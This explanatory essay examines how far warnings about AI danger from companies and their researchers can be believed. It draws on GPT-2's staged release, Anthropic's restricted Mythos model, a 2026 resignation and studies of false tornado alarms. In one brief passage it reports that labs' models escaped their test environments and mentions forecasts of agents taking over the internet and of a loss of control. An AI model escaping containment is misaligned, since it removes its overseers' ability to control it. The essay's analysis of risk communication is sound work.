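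| Who warns | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief if no warning comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 2% |
| Seller | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% | 5% |
| Employee who resigns | 0.2 | 0.01 | 69% | 8% |

The resignation is the strongest evidence because it is 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, compared with 8 times for the expert's warning and 1.3 times for the seller's. But most employees would stay either way, so the absence of a resignation is hardly reassuring.

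The example also shows how companies' warnings could damage scientists' credibility. If the listener can't tell whether a speaker is an expert or a seller, and thinks each equally likely, a warning raises belief only to 20 percent, so an expert's warning loses more than half of its effect.

These results assume that sellers like to sound alarming. Tobacco companies instead hid the dangers of their product for decades. If an AI company would warn with a probability of only 0.3 when the danger was real and 0.02 when it wasn't, its warning would raise belief in the danger to more than 60 percent. So two reasonable people can react to the same corporate warning in opposite ways because they disagree about what helps the company.

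### The model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news. *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts that OpenAI first published a version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Larger versions followed, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. OpenAI called this a staged release. *Staged release* describes the approach as releasing a weaker version first and using the time before stronger versions are released to notice problems.

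Some researchers praised OpenAI's caution, while others suspected a publicity stunt. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, notes that OpenAI gave selected news outlets access to a demonstration while withholding the model from almost everyone else. OpenAI had no commercial product to protect at the time, so it gave up little by delaying the release and gained a great deal of attention. A lab that thought its model was harmless might have done the same, so the delay was weak evidence that OpenAI believed the model was dangerous.

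The harms feared from GPT-2 did not appear, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, probably in part because similar models were already available. The engineer Chip Huyen argued in 2019 that the staged release had done little good because others could easily reproduce the work, though the approach might set a useful precedent.

In 2025 OpenAI partly agreed with its critics, describing its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, objected that OpenAI was rewriting history. He said the company had released the model gradually and shared what it learned at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it. He also feared that OpenAI was preparing to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before delaying a product. By then OpenAI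 made its money by releasing models, which gave it a reason to describe its earlier caution as excessive.

Anyone could download the full model after November 2019, and no disaster followed, so the fears about this model were too strong. The nine-month delay may still have been sensible, because a precaution against an unlikely but serious danger can be worth taking even if the danger never occurs.

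*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic. Clark believed that well-founded forecasts of harm do come true at some point, but that forecasters have "a poor record" of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He considered this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now, because governments rarely give up powers once they have them.

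In the spring of 2026, Clark's company, Anthropic, restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to a group of partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. This time the company published specific evidence. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts.

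Holding back Mythos may also have been good marketing. The partners would eventually pay for access, and the programmer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", though he expected the caution to be justified in this case. OpenBSD's maintainers could check whether the flaw existed, whatever they thought of Anthropic's motives, whereas nobody could check in the same way whether GPT-2 would flood the internet with convincing lies.

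### A resignation and a reply

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, rather than fake. Coxon also said that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

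Coxon also wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as insisting that this was not a "marketing stunt", but his denial is weak evidence, since anyone running a stunt would also deny it.

Coxon's resignation is better evidence than his denial. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *I Agree With Jacob* that he left before his first Anthropic shares vested. The company was about to go public at a valuation above $1 trillion, so he probably gave up a lot of money. He also said he was leaving the industry, which makes it less likely that he was trying to impress another AI company.

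The signal may be weaker than the 69 percent in the example suggests. Coxon had joined Anthropic only that summer, so he had less to lose there than a long-serving colleague, and he gained worldwide fame. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, which shows that he planned the announcement. But planning is weak evidence about his sincerity, because someone who truly feared extinction would also want to reach as many people as possible.

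A larger problem is that the example assumes the listener had one particular person in mind beforehand, when labs have many employees. If 100 employees each had a 1 percent chance of resigning in protest even if there were no real danger, and decided independently, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them did. Learning only that somebody had resigned should then raise the listener's belief that the danger is real from 10 to about 15 percent. The number of people who resign and what their colleagues say about it are much more informative.

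Several colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 percent. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

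Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing" before the share sale. Marketing could explain why an employee would call AI immensely powerful. It doesn't easily explain why Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, because a company that sells itself as the careful choice has little to gain from admitting this.

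Hubinger's estimate was also less novel than the reaction suggested. Geoffrey Hinton had already put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20 percent.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post had about 6 million. paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's account. That may be part of the reason, but the public also had more reason to listen in 2026, after that summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

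The replies show that people inside the labs were sincerely afraid, but they could still be wrong. Someone who already feared AI may have chosen to work at Anthropic for that reason, and might resign in alarm even if the danger were small. If the chance of a resignation without any danger were 5 percent rather than 1 percent, belief in the danger after a resignation would drop from 69 percent to 31 percent. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, not safer, so this selection effect may apply less to him than to Hubinger.

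paddo also complained that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei proposed to keep building at a controlled pace. The complaint was fair in September. It became less so at the end of November, when Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

### One set of warnings, several uses

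Bernie Sanders treated the researchers' words as an admission by the industry and used them to argue for a ban on superintelligence. Admissions can be persuasive because people seldom invent facts that hurt them. But Direct Message News observes that people who read Anthropic's prospectus as a confession tend to leave out its conditions about safeguards and misuse.

Elizabeth Warren was worried that the share sale could harm Americans' retirement savings and the financial system if it went badly. Her argument doesn't depend on extinction being likely. In November she called on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, to protect investors, and accused President Trump's regulators of being "asleep at the switch".

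David Sacks' position was harder to keep consistent, because he had dismissed Anthropic's warnings as a tactic for years and then used Coxon's warning as a reason to pause the share sale. The investigation he wanted could still have shown whether the claims were true and whether the company had been honest with investors.

A fourth response was to accuse the industry of exaggerating the danger. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complains that journalists repeated Coxon's and Hubinger's claims without asking for evidence. Jones considers AI-made bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure serious risks, and fears that constant exaggeration makes people doubt those risks too. This is the clearest version of the claim that companies' warnings undermine everyone else's, but Jones offers no data on what the public believes.

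### Has the wolf failed to come?

Jones lists warnings about job losses and loss of control, and writes that "none of that has come to pass". The list also includes Bill Gates' 2004 forecast that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's forecast about 15 years ago that a person would walk on Mars within ten years. Those two predictions had deadlines and missed them, but they were promises rather than warnings, and neither came from Coxon or Hubinger.

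Many AI warnings are conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that building superintelligence "without more robust alignment" would probably lead to a permanent loss of control. Nobody has built superintelligence, so the warning has not been disproved. It could still be wrong, and he could make it impossible to disprove by changing what he counts as superintelligence or robust alignment.

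Other warnings have dates that haven't arrived yet. In March 2027, people can start checking Amodei's September forecast about a swarm of agents able to take over the internet. A kind of loss of control has already happened on a smaller scale, when the labs' models escaped from their test environments.

Giving a date helps much less when the warning is about extinction. Suppose a listener considers it equally likely that the risk over the next ten years is 10 percent or 0.1 percent. If humanity is still here in 2036, the listener should still give the higher figure a 47 percent chance of having been right, because survival was likely under both. Nobody would be around to learn that a warning of extinction had come true, so people can only ever observe apparent false alarms, which makes past survival poor evidence about a new danger. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do, or of smaller accidents,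 are a fairer test of a forecaster.

### What false alarms do to people

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers can study whether repeated false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States in the summer of 2016 and compared their answers with local weather records. About 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over the previous five years had been a false alarm.

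The actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether residents took protective action, and it was not correlated with the rate they perceived. Residents generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Surprisingly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who pay attention to warnings also notice more of the false ones. Lim and colleagues concluded that worries that false alarms make the public complacent may be overblown.

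Other studies had different results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people about real tornado warnings within a month of the event. They also found that the actual false alarm rate didn't predict what people believed the rate was, but it did predict how they behaved. Lim and colleagues cite an analysis that found tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after accounting for storm strength and how early the warnings came.

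*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports on a survey of 997 residents of Japan's Kyushu region. People who believed that flood warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate, whatever the true rate of false alarms. The effect was weaker among those who felt pleased or relieved when a flood didn't come.

People disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Forecasters count a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period, but some residents in Trainor and colleagues' survey used quite different definitions. AI warnings are vaguer than tornado warnings. Whether someone thinks the 2023 pause letter was a false alarm depends on whether they took it as a prediction of imminent disaster or as a request for time to prepare.

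Even a good warning system produces many false alarms when precautions take little time or money. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) studied this with a simple game of 100 rounds. In each round, a player could pay a fixed cost for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. If protection costs 25 tokens, it is worth buying whenever the chance of a loss is above 25 percent, even though it may turn out to be unnecessary almost three times in four. Similarly, sheltering after a tornado warning makes sense even if most warnings are false, because it takes only a few minutes.

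Protection cost some players 75 tokens, so without further information their best choice was to take the risk. Bolton and Katok told some of these players the exact chance of a loss in each round and gave others only a recommendation. When the danger was high, players who saw the probabilities were more likely to pay for protection than those who got recommendations. Recommendations gave a false impression of certainty, and players trusted them less after false alarms. Giving players both the probability and the recommendation provided most of the benefits of each.

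*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a similar result from an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but adding a probability to the forecast improved decisions and made people more willing to follow advice.

This supports Hubinger's choice to give a number instead of announcing that AI will kill everyone. But the players in Bolton and Katok's game received true probabilities and saw the outcome of every round, while Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Axios notes that people inside a lab can use a 10 percent estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but outsiders may hear it the way they would hear an aircraft maker announce a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

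The harm done by a false alarm also matters. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) describes an evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière in 1976 and 1977. The feared eruption never came, but later observers judged the evacuation justified, whereas failures to warn before other eruptions drew lasting criticism. A six-week delay to an AI model would be similarly easy to forgive if the feared danger never appeared. A permanent ban would be a much more disruptive precaution, so its supporters need stronger evidence.

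### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics argue that even a believable extinction warning does harm if it draws attention away from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total.

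The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The next, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the last, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: extinction and similar catastrophes, AI's present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

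The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In the last experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

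In the May experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger June sample.

These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about everyday harms. However, they measured opinions straight after people read a few headlines. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, while a regulator with 20 staff has to divide them between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that the results leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

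*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions an earlier step in the distraction argument. Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry. Even if the warnings did bring in money, that would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

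Hoes and Gilardi's experiments varied the danger but not who warned of it, so they can't show whether people trust a company less than a scientist. An experiment that varied the source could also test Jones's fear that companies damage scientists' credibility. One group would read a company's warning and then a scientist's, while another would read only the scientist's. If the scientist persuaded the first group less, Jones's fear would have some support.

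### Making a warning easier to check

The four warnings below differ in how much a sceptical listener can do with them.

| Warning | When people can check it | Evidence others can examine | Cost to the person or company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | No date given | Weaker versions of the model, then the full one after nine months | Small |
| Anthropic on Mythos, 2026 | Immediately, for flaws it has disclosed | Specific flaws in public software | Delayed sales, partly offset by paying partners |
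| Coxon, 2026 | End of the decade | Colleagues' confirmation that they share the fear | A job and unvested shares |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Within a decade | His admission that there is no plan, which colleagues could dispute | Possible trouble with his employer |

Published evidence and outside tests can do the most to make a company's warnings believable, because they work even if listeners distrust its motives. In the original example, a seller's warning raised belief only to 13 percent. Suppose the company may warn only if an independent tester confirms the danger, which happens in 90 percent of cases where the danger is real and 10 percent where it isn't. The warning would then raise belief to 57 percent, more than a disinterested expert's word would. Outside testing works only if the tester is free to publish a disappointing result and doesn't depend on the company for its income.

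Disclosing interests mainly helps speakers who have none. In the example, a scientist's warning raises belief to 47 percent if the listener knows that the scientist has nothing to sell, but only to 20 percent if the listener can't tell. Relevant interests include shares in an AI company, funding from a campaign group and plans to start a rival lab. Knowing about them helps a listener judge how much weight to give a warning, but doesn't settle whether the warning is true.

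Dated predictions are most useful when people will be around to see whether they come true. "AI could kill us all by 2030" is nearly impossible to score. It is much easier to score a forecast that by a certain month a model will be able to take over a hospital's network without help, especially if the forecaster says beforehand what would count as a failure. When forecasters publish many such predictions, others can check how often the events they call 10 percent likely happen.

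Acting against one's own interests is the hardest practice to fake, which gives OpenAI's pauses in training and Anthropic's delay some credibility. For an employee, though, this can mean giving up influence. Coxon became more believable by leaving Anthropic, but he no longer has a say in what it builds. Hubinger still does, but sceptics will keep pointing out that Anthropic pays him.
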